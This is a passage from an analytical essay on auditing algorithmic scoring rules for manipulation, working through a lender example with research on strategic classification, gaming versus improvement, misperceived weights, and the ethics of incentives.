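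One test is whether the system presses on a weakness, which depends on whom the designer targets and when. A savings bonus open to everybody all year does not single out anyone's weak point, but it could if the designer used a model to predict which customers were least able to think clearly that day and gave them an hour to accept. The test should cover people's circumstances as well as their psychology. Poverty can make pressure very hard to resist even though it is not a defect of reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists financial desperation among the sources of vulnerability to manipulation.

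A well-meaning auditor is most likely to go wrong on the question "Does it serve the person's own reasons?" *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, describes a range of sales practices as manipulative. The critic Sarah Skwire objected that they had inferred manipulation from choices they would not have made themselves, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they were. An applicant who spends $80 on the cosmetic feature when saving would cost her $200 may have nothing wrong with her judgement, since she may need the other $120 for rent.

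## Checking whether the rewarded behaviour is a real improvement

Saving makes an applicant more likely to repay her loan, while buying the cosmetic feature does not. This distinction looks like a natural way to separate fair incentives from exploitation, since a lender has an obvious reason to reward people for becoming better borrowers but seems to have none to reward them for buying something useless. To use this distinction as a check, an auditor needs a definition of improvement that doesn't depend on how respectable the behaviour looks.

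Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, supply one. Each applicant has a prediction, which is the rule's output, and a true label, which is the thing the designer wants to predict (here, whether she would repay). If her response to the rule changes the prediction but not the label, it is gaming. If it changes the label for the better as well, it is improvement. For a whole population, the measure is:

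improvement = (average true label after people respond) − (average true label before)

Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants would repay if nobody reacted to the rule, and 76 would repay once some of them have saved to meet it. The improvement is six percentage points. If those applicants had all bought the cosmetic feature instead, 70 would still repay and the improvement would be zero, however much their scores rose. The comparison has to include rejected applicants, because a lender can raise the repayment rate among its borrowers just by choosing them better. That makes the improvement hard to measure, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

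By this definition, a rule incentivises gaming whenever the average doesn't rise, so even a rule that nobody reacts to counts. The average can also rise while some people get worse. Miller and colleagues give a second version of the measure for people with a particular set of features, which would be better for an auditor to use.

### Correlation is not enough

In the invented example, saving makes repayment more likely by assumption. A real lender would have records in which savers repay more often, which could have two explanations. Saving may give people a cushion that helps them repay, or careful people may both save and repay. If only the second is true, a careless applicant who saves $200 to get a loan is no more likely to repay it.

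Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may be more likely to contribute. Contributions predict skill either way, but rewarding them produces better engineers only in the first case. Intuition is a poor guide to whether a reward will bring real improvement. They cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't make them more productive, though it sounds as if it should.

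They also prove that nobody can reliably design for improvement without causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure takes data and a description of how hard each change is for people to make, then either returns a rule that causes improvement or reports that no such rule exists. This procedure could determine the direction of causation between two linked variables, A and B, if B is treated as the true label and people can change only A. If A causes B, some rule will get people to change A in a way that raises B, and the procedure will find it. If B causes A, changing A does not affect B, so the procedure must report that no rule exists. Repeating this for every link reveals all the causal directions. Observational data alone generally can't determine those directions, so any procedure that succeeds must get causal information from another source.

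The proof assumes that wherever one variable causes another, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. This holds in many standard models, but not all. The result means that a designer whose only evidence is a correlation hasn't supported the claim that her rule encourages improvement. The lender could get better evidence by paying a random group of customers to save and comparing their later repayment with everyone else's.

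Rewarding a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still improve the outcome, so an auditor can't rule out improvement just by checking whether each rewarded feature is a cause. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, for example, but rewarding exam scores gets people to study if studying is the easiest way to raise them. Miller and colleagues construct a similar case, in which the rule uses only a consequence of the true label. When it is easier for people to raise that consequence and the real cause together than to raise the consequence alone, they raise both, and the label improves. The auditor therefore has to know how hard each way of raising a feature is for people, as well as what causes what.

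Practical training methods tend to assume that the designer already knows which features affect the outcome. In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) sort features into those people can't change, those that are useful to change because they affect the outcome, and those that are useless to change because they don't. Their training objective penalises errors that arise when people alter only the useless features, and rewards rules that accept people who alter only the useful ones. The designer chooses the weight on this reward, and if it is high enough, the rule accepts everybody. They leave the sorting to causal inference, and treat any feature whose effect is unknown as useless to change. That is a sensible default for a lender, although it will sometimes discourage a change that would have helped.

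### The weight at which the applicant starts to save

Suppose the lender has established that saving really does help people repay. It now needs weights that make saving the cheaper way to gain a point. Let the two weights add up to 1, and call the weight on savings w, so that the cosmetic feature has weight 1 − w. With units still costing $100 and $40, the applicant who is one point short saves when:

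100/w < 40/(1 − w)

Both weights are positive, so multiplying out gives 100(1 − w) < 40w, or 100 < 140w. Saving is cheaper when w is above 5/7, about 0.71. For example, at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gaining the missing point costs her $125 through saving and $200 through the cosmetic feature, so she saves.

Her choice depends only on the ratio of the weights. A unit of savings costs her two and a half times as much as a unit of the cosmetic feature, so she will choose savings only if each unit earns more than two and a half times as many points. The lender that kept its savings weight at 0.5 therefore had to bring the cosmetic weight below 0.2.

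*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. When the costs of changing features simply add up, a person who knows the scoring rule can do no better than to change only the feature that earns the most points per dollar. Those points include any earned through effects on other features. If saving also reduced her overdrafts, and the lender scored overdrafts too, each unit of savings would earn points twice, and she would switch to saving at a lower savings weight.

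The sharp switch depends on that assumption about costs. If each further unit of a feature is harder to get than the last, people spread their effort over everything that earns points. Under one standard cost formula of this kind, with cost factors of 100 for savings and 40 for the cosmetic feature, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the applicant would add five units of the cosmetic feature for every eight units of savings. Chen and colleagues use costs of this kind and find that if a useless feature has any weight at all, nearly everyone who changes their features to get accepted will change that one too. The only way to stop the waste completely is then to drop the feature, which also loses the lender any information it gave about people who hadn't altered it. A designer should find out which kind of costs applicants face before relying on a threshold like 5/7.

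### When no choice of weights will work

Reweighting works in the example because the lender can tell saving apart from the cosmetic purchase. But a designer often sees only a result that people can reach in several ways. If the lender scores an applicant's balance on the day she applies, she can raise it by saving for months or by borrowing from her brother for an afternoon, and putting more weight on the balance rewards both equally.

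Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out which kinds of effort a designer can induce when she can't see the effort. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and a student divides a fixed amount of effort among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers. Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. For either score considered alone, a unit of dishonest effort adds more points than a unit of studying.

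The teacher can still get the student to study. If the two marks count equally, a unit of studying adds 2 to the final grade and a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5. With these numbers, and no diminishing returns, the student does best by studying as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for everything, the student cheats. Studying can be the better choice because it raises both marks. Restaurant ratings may work similarly. An owner can buy fake reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings both real reviews and real visitors.

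A grading scheme can make the student study only if she can't get the same marks with less effort by cheating and copying. To match one unit of studying, she needs two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, which together take more effort than she saves. If cheating and copying each added 5 points, she would need only two fifths of a unit of each and could use the remaining fifth to raise her grade. In that case, no scheme that rewards higher marks would make her study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scheme of that kind can induce the effort the designer wants, a simple weighted sum can. So if a lender can't find weights that work, a more complicated formula on the same data won't help, and the lender has to measure something else, such as the average balance over a year.

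### What the defence costs people who already qualify

Making a rule harder to game also burdens some people who were already qualified. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) introduced social burden, the measure mentioned earlier of how much effort or money qualified people must spend to be accepted. In their model, any rule amounts to a cutoff on how likely a person is to be qualified, and a designer defends against gaming by raising the cutoff. They prove that any rule more accurate than the best rule designed without considering people's reactions also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any that a sensible designer would consider. They argue that designers should usually choose a cutoff between those two rules, and that machine learning research had mostly considered only those two.

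The burden is also uneven. Suppose two groups of qualified people have the same features, but every change costs the second group one and a half times as much. If the first group's average burden is $100, the second's is $150. Raising the cutoff enough to double the first group's burden also doubles the second's, so the gap between them grows from $50 to $100. Differences like this are common. For example, a rich person can buy social media followers, while others have to win them one at a time.

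A gap also opens if qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff would widen the gap between them. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed the cost of raising a score by a point, so the study establishes the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

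Their model treats every reaction as gaming, but they accept that the burden may be justified if a rule gets unqualified people to improve. Under the lender's new weights, a creditworthy applicant who is one point short needs $125 to be approved, up from $80 under the old ones. She didn't need to become a better borrower, so the extra $45 is a burden on her, though a lighter one than it looks because she keeps the $125.

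### When a firm profits from improvement

A firm can prefer that its applicants improve even if it doesn't care about them. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a firm that earns money on each qualified person it accepts and loses money on each unqualified one. The firm announces a cutoff score, and then each person manipulates their score, improves or does nothing. Improving takes more effort than manipulating but tends to raise the score further, and nobody knows in advance exactly how much either will raise it. An unqualified person who improves becomes qualified.

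How people respond to the firm's cutoff depends on how hard it is to improve. When improving is easy, people far below the cutoff do nothing, those nearer to it improve, and those just short of it manipulate, because a small boost will probably be enough for them. When improving is hard, nobody improves, and everyone who reacts manipulates. Moving the cutoff changes who responds in which way, but it can't get people to improve when improving is hard.

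Under a fairly long list of technical conditions, a firm that anticipates these reactions sets a higher cutoff than one that ignores them. Fewer unqualified people can then get accepted through manipulation, and if improvement is easy enough, more people choose it. More qualified people also manipulate, because some who would have been accepted without effort now fall below the cutoff. The firm doesn't mind this, since it makes money on qualified people however they were accepted. It therefore prefers to induce improvement when improvement is easy enough for people to choose, but it does not object to gaming as such.

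Alhanouti and Naghizadeh then add fairness constraints, which require the firm to accept either the same share of each group or the same share of each group's qualified members. A firm typically meets such a constraint by lowering the cutoff for the disadvantaged group and raising it for the other. The lower cutoff weakens the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve and makes it easier for its unqualified members to get accepted through manipulation. In simulations based on real credit-score distributions, a firm that ignored how people would respond cut the Black group's cutoff sharply to equalise acceptance rates, and fewer members of that group ended up qualified than without the constraint. Its acceptance rates were also unequal once people had responded. A firm that anticipated people's responses lowered the cutoff only modestly and kept most of the group's incentive to improve.

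This is a good reason to include reactions when designing for fairness, but a weaker reason to want high cutoffs. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh credit a higher cutoff with encouraging improvement, but Milli and colleagues count it as a burden on qualified people, and a lower one spares some members of the disadvantaged group an expense. The model may also overstate the benefit of improvement, because it assumes that everyone who makes the effort becomes qualified. If some people make the effort and still can't repay, the case for a high cutoff is weaker.

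### Passing the test without being fair

People can be tricked into a real improvement. Suppose the lender falsely warns customers that anyone without savings will soon lose their account. Some of them panic and start saving, and they do become more likely to repay. The causal test gives this warning the same result as an honest savings bonus that changes behaviour equally, because the test compares outcomes and doesn't measure what people believed when they acted. The warning is still a lie, and it counts as manipulation under any account that covers trickery.

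A rule can also fail this test without its designer having manipulated anyone. Milli and colleagues mention universities that stopped requiring standardised tests, which can cost applicants hundreds of dollars. Sitting one doesn't make an applicant a better student. If the university also learns almost nothing new from the scores, the requirement is wasteful, but an applicant who understands all this and pays the fee has not been fooled or worn down. When a rule fails, a useful next step is to find out who profits from the waste. A university that gains nothing from the fees has probably just been careless, whereas the lender that earns a commission on the cosmetic feature has a motive to keep the rule.

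The test's most serious limitation is that the designer chooses the label. Suppose a credit card company wants to predict how profitable each customer will be, and gives better scores to people who carry a balance from month to month. Customers respond by carrying larger balances and paying more interest. They really do become more profitable, so by the causal test the company has induced improvement, even though its customers are now poorer. Repayment is a better label than profit, but it isn't the same as the borrower's good either, since someone can become more likely to repay by skipping meals.

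Efthymiou and colleagues distinguish whether a change improves the outcome from whether the change is desirable. A patient can lower her risk of heart disease by eating better or by taking statins, but a doctor may prefer the diet because drugs can have side effects. In their model the designer decides which changes are desirable, and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's the designer decides which effort is valuable. That is reasonable for a doctor who has the patient's interests at heart, but an auditor can't assume that of every designer. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's worry about a child-welfare tool that counted a family's use of public services, such as food stamps, towards its risk score. Families might avoid help they needed for fear of raising their score.

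An auditor should therefore apply the test twice, once with the designer's label and once with a measure of how the scored people fare. For the lender, the second measure might be whether applicants who saved for the loan fell behind on rent.

### When people are entitled to game

Designers may not always be right to prevent gaming. Miller and colleagues note that "good" and "bad" in work on gaming usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system, and they cite work that takes the users' side. For *When Users Control the Algorithms* (2019), Burrell, Kahn and colleagues collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and studied a sample closely. Users tried to influence the algorithm to reach a wider audience, manage their communities and resist what they saw as intrusions. Some of these efforts harmed other users, but many had a decent purpose. Burrell and colleagues argue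 that some control over the systems that classify us is a matter of dignity, not only a means to better results.

The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky define gaming in much the same way as Miller and colleagues do, but hold that the motives for it run "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble". On this view, a person may be justified in gaming a rule even if doing so makes the rule less accurate. People can also control their credit scores by paying off debt, which involves no gaming.

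Sometimes the operator of a system decides what counts as gaming it and what counts as honest effort. In 2011 the retailer J.C. Penney rose in Google's results because many irrelevant pages linked to its site, and Google pushed it far down the rankings when this came out. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, describes how the sociologist Malte Ziewitz drew on this case and on fieldwork among British consultants who help websites rank higher. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad ways of doing this, and the consultants have to work in the grey area between them. Ziewitz concludes that designers should stop dividing users into honest ones and cheats. Kozlowska adds that some of what operators call gaming may be resistance to an unequal relationship, and she wonders whether a struggling small business deserves the same treatment as a large retailer.

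The argument is most persuasive where the rule is wrong about someone. A creditworthy applicant who is one point short can buy the cosmetic feature and get a loan that she will repay. She corrects the lender's mistake at her own expense, and in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model the firm is better off for it. The argument is much weaker if the applicant knows she can't repay, or if loans are limited and each successful gamer takes one from somebody else. Gaming also takes time, money and knowledge, so a right to game would most benefit people who already have these. A lender that wants to respect the creditworthy applicant's claim could let her challenge the score directly, which would save her the $80.

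## Checking whether the system gains from people's mistakes

The lender weights savings at 0.8 and the cosmetic feature at 0.2, so gaining a point costs $125 through savings and $200 through the cosmetic feature. Saving is cheaper, but that only helps applicants who know it. An applicant who believes the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 will think a point costs about $167 through savings and $100 through the cosmetic feature. She will buy the cosmetic feature and waste her money, even though the rule rewards real improvement. If the lender also sells the cosmetic feature, an auditor needs to find out how much of its income comes from this misunderstanding.

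### Responding to the wrong weights

*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) adds this kind of error to the standard model. The weights add up to 1. Each person can make only a limited effort, and she chooses the change that she thinks will get her over the firm's cutoff with the least effort. She calculates this using the weights as she perceives them, w(θ), while the firm decides using the true weights, θ. Her response is therefore b(x, w(θ)) instead of the standard model's b(x, θ).

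One choice they suggest for w is a formula that economists use to describe how people distort probabilities. For the most important feature it is:

perceived weight = exp(−(−ln θ)^γ)

If γ is 1, she sees the weight correctly. Lower values make a large weight look smaller, and the rest of the weight seems to go to the other features. The applicant above makes this mistake with γ at 0.45, so a true weight of 0.8 looks like about 0.6 and the other feature's 0.2 looks like about 0.4.

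Comparing these responses with those of people who see the weights correctly, Ebrahimi and colleagues find six ways to go wrong:

| What she believes | What she does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Her score is already high enough | Nothing | The firm refuses her, though she could have reached the cutoff |
| The cutoff is beyond her budget | Nothing | The firm refuses her, though she could have reached the cutoff |
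| The cutoff is within her budget | Makes an effort | The firm refuses her, and her whole budget would not have been enough |
| Her score is too low | Makes an effort | The firm accepts her, as it would have done anyway |
| The cutoff is nearer than it is | Makes too little effort | She falls short |
| The cutoff is farther than it is | Makes too much effort | The firm accepts her, but she could have spent less |

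If people spread their effort over several features, a misperception only changes how they divide it. When costs simply add up, as in the lender example, a modest misperception can lead a person to spend all their money on the wrong feature.

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a firm can gain or lose when people are bad at gaming its rule. It gains when their mistakes mostly keep out unqualified people, because it makes fewer bad acceptances. If the mistakes mostly keep out qualified people, the firm loses good customers and would have done better had people gamed the rule competently. In one of their simulations, the firm knew about the misperceptions and chose its rule accordingly, yet it still did worse than it would have with rational people, while the qualified people did better. So an auditor can't assume that people's mistakes always help the firm and hurt the people.

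### What people did with an accurate chart

To see whether real people make such mistakes, Ebrahimi and colleagues recruited 100 participants online in September 2024, with quotas to match the US population on education and gender. Each participant advised an imaginary family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the system's true weights. The study randomly varied whether participants saw two features (a résumé and a cover letter) or four (with an interview and a LinkedIn profile added), and whether the weights were similar or very different. The first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points each to that feature's score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each.

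When the features had similar weights, 21 of 27 people found a best answer with two features, and 14 of 25 did with four. When the weights were very different, 5 of 24 found one with two features, and 1 of 24 did with four. On average, people spent 2.13 hours too little on the most important feature in the two-feature version and 4.11 hours too little in the four-feature version, where the best plan was to spend eight hours on it. The best plan in the four-feature version also included no time on the LinkedIn profile, but 18 of the 24 participants spent some on it.

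Ebrahimi and colleagues take this as support for their model of misperceived weights. I think a simpler habit, dividing the hours evenly, could explain much of it. When the weights were similar, an even split was one of many answers that counted as best, so somebody who ignored the chart and used one would have got full marks. When the weights differed, an even split was well off the best answer, and people's average errors were between 70% and 75% of the errors it would have produced. Ebrahimi and colleagues themselves suggest that the people who gave time to LinkedIn may have disliked leaving any feature untouched.

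The cause matters to a designer who wants to fix the problem, because a clearer chart might help people who misread the weights but would do little for people who like to spread their effort. The participants also had nothing of their own at stake, and the survey took about five and a half minutes, so real applicants might take more care. But the study shows that a designer can publish an accurate explanation and still get responses that are far from the best.

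### Training against loss aversion and long shots

People also depart from the standard model in how they value costs and chances. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on simulated people who follow prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. These people are loss-averse, so a cost weighs more with them than an equal gain (2.25 times as much by default). They judge outcomes against a reference point, a rough idea of where they stand, such as a student's sense after an exam that she got seventy-something. They also distort probabilities, by default treating a 5% chance as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.

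A designer who assumes people are rational can make two kinds of error when they aren't. *Over-defence* means guarding against gaming that doesn't happen. The designer raises the cutoff to offset the expected gaming, but many people don't bother, perhaps because they give the expense more weight than the loan. The rule then refuses qualified people whom the original cutoff would have accepted. *Under-defence* means guarding too little. Some people are so afraid of refusal, or so optimistic about a small chance of approval, that they change their features more than a rational person would. The rule then accepts unqualified people whom the designer didn't expect to reach the cutoff.

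Lv and colleagues compared their classifier with one trained on rational responses, using six data sets. When the simulated people were biased, the rational-response classifier was right 65% to 78% of the time and theirs 75% to 89%. The improvement was 9 to 13 percentage points on every data set, and 4 to 9 points when a fifth of the people were rational. Modelling only one of the three biases lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with modelling all three.

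When everyone was rational, the new classifier was about a point more accurate on three data sets and less accurate on the other three, by 3.2 points on census income records. Lv and colleagues' conclusion that allowing for bias doesn't compromise accuracy on rational people therefore seems too generous. A bigger reservation is that the people's biases came from the same body of theory that the classifier was trained on. The results are good evidence that a correct model of people's biases helps, but they do little to show that prospect theory correctly describes loan applicants.

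They also describe how a designer could estimate the strength of each bias from records of people's features before and after they responded to a rule. The designer would then know roughly how far applicants err and in which direction, and could use that knowledge to improve accuracy, but also to sell things.

### Taking the mistake away

The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says it is sufficient for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour by steps that work "only because the person is unaware" of them. We can test for this by imagining that she is aware of the steps and asking whether they would still change her behaviour. Noggle's account of manipulation as induced mistake suggests that we should also imagine her other mistakes corrected.

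An auditor can turn these two ideas into a calculation. It isn't an established metric, and neither philosopher proposed it. She keeps the design fixed and replaces the predicted responses with *informed responses*, meaning what people would do if they understood the rule and made no systematic error about it. Then she sees how much of the designer's gain disappears:

gain from mistakes = (designer's gain from predicted responses) − (designer's gain from informed responses)

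Suppose the lender sells the cosmetic feature at $40 a unit. An applicant is one point short of approval, which is worth more than $200 to her, as before.

| | She believes 0.6 and 0.4 | She knows it is 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | Buys 2.5 cosmetic units | Adds 1.25 units of savings |
| What it costs her | $100 | $125 |
| Points she expects | 1 | 1 |
| Points she gets | 0.5 | 1 |
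| The lender's decision | Refusal | Approval |
| The lender's sales income | $100 | $0 |

All of the lender's sales income from her depends on the mistake. She paid $100, gained half a point and was refused the loan, but $125 in her own savings account would have got her approved.

The lender's total gain may differ from its sales income. If it would have earned $60 on her loan, her mistake leaves it $40 better off, ignoring the cost of supplying the cosmetic feature. If it would have earned $150, her mistake costs it $50, which gives it a commercial reason to explain the weights better. An auditor should work out both the total gain and the sales income, because a lender can lose money overall from people's confusion while its sales department profits from it.

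She should also do the calculation person by person, since the effects of mistakes can offset each other in a total. Suppose 100 such applicants share the same mistaken belief, and 20 of them find it twice as hard to save. At present each buys 2.5 cosmetic units, so the lender takes in $10,000. If they all understood the weights, 80 would save and buy nothing. The other 20 would need $250 to gain a point through savings, so they would each buy five cosmetic units for $200 and get their loans. Sales would fall by 60%, to $4,000. The 80 who would have bought nothing provided 80% of the original income, but total sales fall by less than that because the mistake had made the other 20 buy too little.

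This calculation does not flag the lender that earns a commission on the cosmetic feature and publishes everything. The lender's applicants already understand the rule, so their informed response is the same as their actual one and none of the lender's gain disappears. An auditor needs another way to detect this kind of exploitation.

### Three uses for a model of people's errors

A designer can use a model of people's errors to score people accurately despite the errors, to help them avoid the errors, or to choose a rule or an explanation because it produces errors. As with the response term, an auditor who finds such a model in the code can infer little about which of these purposes it serves.

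Lv and colleagues use their model to score people accurately. This can spare qualified people some harm. For example, a lender has less reason to set a high cutoff if it knows that many good applicants won't bother to game its rule.

To help people avoid errors, the lender could use its model to compare truthful explanations and pick the one that brings applicants closest to the informed response. Instead of showing the bar chart, it might tell the applicant that she can close her gap by saving $125 or by spending $200 on the cosmetic feature. This does the arithmetic for her, so it might help even if her real problem is a habit of spreading effort. Ebrahimi and colleagues leave the design of such explanations to future work.

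The remaining use is the one to worry about, and it can make a rule look better than before. Suppose applicants misperceive weights according to the formula above with γ = 0.45, and the lender trains its weights only to maximise sales of the cosmetic feature. The lender would raise the weight on savings from its starting value of 0.8. As the cosmetic feature's weight falls, applicants think they need more units of it to gain a point, and they keep buying as long as that seems cheaper than saving. When the true weight on savings reaches 0.91, they perceive it as about 0.71. A point then seems to cost $141 through savings and $137 through the cosmetic feature, so the applicant spends $137 on about 3.4 units. She gains only about 0.3 of a point and the lender refuses her, although she could have gained the full point through savings for $110.

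The lender's published rule now puts 91% of the weight on savings, yet the lender sells each applicant more of the useless feature than before. Gradient descent on the sales objective could reach this rule because the response term depends on the misperceived weights. An auditor who checked only whether the rule makes saving the cheaper route would think the rule had improved.

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues study a designer who is harder to classify. People are uncertain which rule the designer is using, and the designer releases truthful but possibly incomplete information about it to shape their responses and make its decisions more accurate. Such a designer may rely on people's ignorance, but it does so to improve accuracy. Whether it is entitled to withhold part of the rule is a separate question from whether it gains from people's mistakes.

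An auditor can learn more from the objective and the alternatives the designer rejected than from the bias model. If the lender tested several explanations, its records should include how well applicants understood each one and how many sales each one led to. A lender that kept the explanation with the highest sales and the worst understanding would need to justify that choice.

### Products that look better than they are

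The lender's applicant may not stay mistaken for long. If the lender tells her that she is still half a point short after buying 2.5 units, she can work out that each unit earns 0.2 of a point, and she will probably save next time. If it tells her only that it has refused her, she may blame something else and buy more. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that knows more than its users. In the model, whether that knowledge helps or harms users depends on how long their mistakes last.

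In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, each either good or worthless. A worthless product's faults eventually show, but some worthless products are *glossy*, which means that their faults stay hidden for a while. The user knows how common glossy products are. She doesn't realise that the platform can now use data on similar customers to tell which products are glossy for people like her, so she draws no conclusions from what it chooses to offer.

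The price always equals the probability she assigns to the product being good, and a good product is worth 1. She therefore breaks even on average when the platform knows no more than she does. Suppose she starts by giving a product a 50% chance of being good, half of all worthless products are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. As she keeps using the product without trouble, she rightly rules out the worthless products that would have disappointed her by now, and her estimate rises towards two thirds. If the platform picked the product because it was glossy, she pays a price that rises from 0.50 towards 0.67 for a worthless product. The platform prefers this product to an ordinary one with the same apparent quality, because an ordinary one might disappoint her at any moment and end the sales.

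The same knowledge can help her. In this example, a product that the platform knows isn't glossy has a two-thirds chance of being good, which is higher than she thinks. If gloss wears off quickly, the platform can't earn much from glossy products, so it does better by steering her towards the others. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra information makes users better off on average when gloss is short-lived enough, and worse off when it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise in both cases, so an auditor can't infer from a rise in profits that users were harmed.

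They also find that a wider choice of products can hurt users, because it gives the platform more chances to find a glossy one. This holds only when the gloss lasts a long time, the products look about equally good at first, and the range is already large enough.

These theorems are about an invented market and don't estimate how long gloss lasts in a real one. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions websites that favour credit cards and subscriptions with delayed costs, and streaming services that identify which videos particular viewers will find addictive. Delayed costs seem to fit long-lasting gloss well, but the examples illustrate the model without testing it.

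The informed-response comparison can flag a platform that is helping its users. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users drew conclusions from the platform's offers, one simple outcome is that they would treat any product other than the one they already rated highest as a sign of manipulation. The platform could then make no use of its extra information and would lose all the profit it had gained from it. This would happen even when gloss is short-lived, and in that case users would lose too, because the platform had been using its information to find them better products. So an auditor who finds that a gain depends on people being unaware should also check whether being unaware leaves them worse off.

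### What counts as an informed response

An auditor can't observe informed responses directly, so she has to decide what a hypothetical informed applicant would know and how well that applicant would reason. Telling people the rule isn't enough to make their responses informed. Participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study saw the true weights, yet 42 of the 48 whose weights differed greatly from one another still missed the best answer. The auditor could measure what people do after a clearer explanation, or calculate what they would do if they understood the rule perfectly. The measurement reflects real behaviour but may still include some mistakes, while the calculation depends entirely on her assumptions about what people want.

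Those assumptions are hardest to defend when a supposed bias might be a preference. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of losing a $100 fee, and the lender sells her cover against the loss for $8. The cover is worth $5 on average, but if she weights a 5% chance as if it were 11%, it feels worth about $11, so she buys it. An auditor who treats her overweighting as an error will find that all the income from the cover depends on a mistake. Another auditor may say that she knew the odds and happily paid the extra $3 to stop worrying, and conclude that none of the income depends on a mistake. A better calculation won't settle this disagreement, which is much the same as the one among philosophers about whose standard makes a belief or an emotion faulty.

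The auditor can sensibly start by correcting the plainest errors, false beliefs about the rule's weights, since hardly anyone would defend those as a matter of taste. She can report how much of the gain disappears, and then report separately what happens if she also removes loss aversion or distorted probabilities. The cosmetic feature fails at the first step. The fee cover fails only at the second, so a reader who thinks people are entitled to worry as much as they like can disregard that result.

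People can also depart from the calculated best response without making a mistake. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated applicants who asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 how to divide their effort, without giving the chatbots the scoring rule. They simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including loans and hiring. In most settings, applicants who followed the advice raised their scores and real qualifications, on average, about as much as the rational model predicted, but they spread their effort more evenly across the features. The study included no real applicants, but the result suggests that people can do well without knowing the rule, and in ways the standard model wouldn't predict.

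Holding the design fixed also limits what the comparison can show. If all the lender's applicants suddenly understood the weights, the lender would probably change them or charge more for something else. The comparison measures how much the present design earns from mistakes, not how people would fare once the lender had adjusted. In the simulation where qualified people did better when the population was biased than when it was rational, the firm had chosen a different rule for each population.

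### Profiting from a mistake and causing one

A shop may sell umbrellas to people who overestimate the chance of rain, profiting from a mistake it did nothing to cause. Few people would call this manipulation, but more might if the shop posted false weather forecasts in its window. The informed-response comparison gives the same result in both cases, because customers who knew the real chance of rain would not buy the umbrellas.

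The lender falls between these two shops. If its chart was accurate and applicants misread it, the lender told them nothing false. Noggle's account requires the manipulator to *induce* the mistake, so an auditor would need evidence that the lender's choices produced the misreading. She could get some by having the lender show the chart to a random half of its applicants and give the other half a sentence stating the cost of each route in dollars. If the second group buys much less of the cosmetic feature, the lender's choice of explanation is at least part of the cause.

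It also matters what the lender knew. A lender that never modelled its applicants' errors might honestly believe that they bought the cosmetic feature for reasons of their own. A lender that trained its weights on a model of misperceived weights can't say that, because its own system predicted that applicants would pay $100 and be refused. It may not have caused the mistake, but it could have corrected it by adding one sentence to its website. The case against the lender is even stronger if it runs the trial, sees sales collapse in the group that got the dollar figures, and goes back to using the chart for everyone, because it is then making money by choosing an explanation that it knows will mislead people.

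## Checking whether the incentive is legitimate and accepted

If the lender that earns a commission on the cosmetic feature publishes everything, it passes the check for gains from mistakes, because its applicants know what they are buying. An auditor still has to ask whether the lender could legitimately require applicants to buy something useless to get a loan, and whether they could have refused.

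### Incentives as a form of power

The political theorist Ruth Grant (2006), in *Ethics and Incentives*, treats incentives as a form of power because, like coercion and persuasion, they are ways for some people to get others to do what they want. Economists usually describe an incentive as a trade, and on this view the only ethical question is whether both sides agreed freely. In an interview with the CFA Institute, Grant rejects the common view that persuasion is always better than bargaining, and bargaining better than coercion. A state may coerce people to enforce a just law, while fraud is a kind of persuasion and blackmail is a kind of bargain. An auditor who establishes that a lender made an offer and not a threat therefore still has to check whether the offer was legitimate.

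Grant judges incentives by their purpose, by whether people respond voluntarily, and by their effect on the character of everyone involved. A Cato Institute review of her 2011 book, *Strings Attached*, describes how she applies these standards. Plea bargaining fails the test of purpose, even if both sides want the deal. Courts exist to find the truth and do justice, but a plea bargain lets a guilty defendant off lightly or gets an innocent one to plead guilty out of fear of something worse. In another case, medical researchers offered disabled children places in a better facility if their parents let them be infected with hepatitis. Grant objects that the offer was meant to overcome the parents' inclination to protect their children. She also worries that paying pupils to learn can crowd out their own wish to learn.

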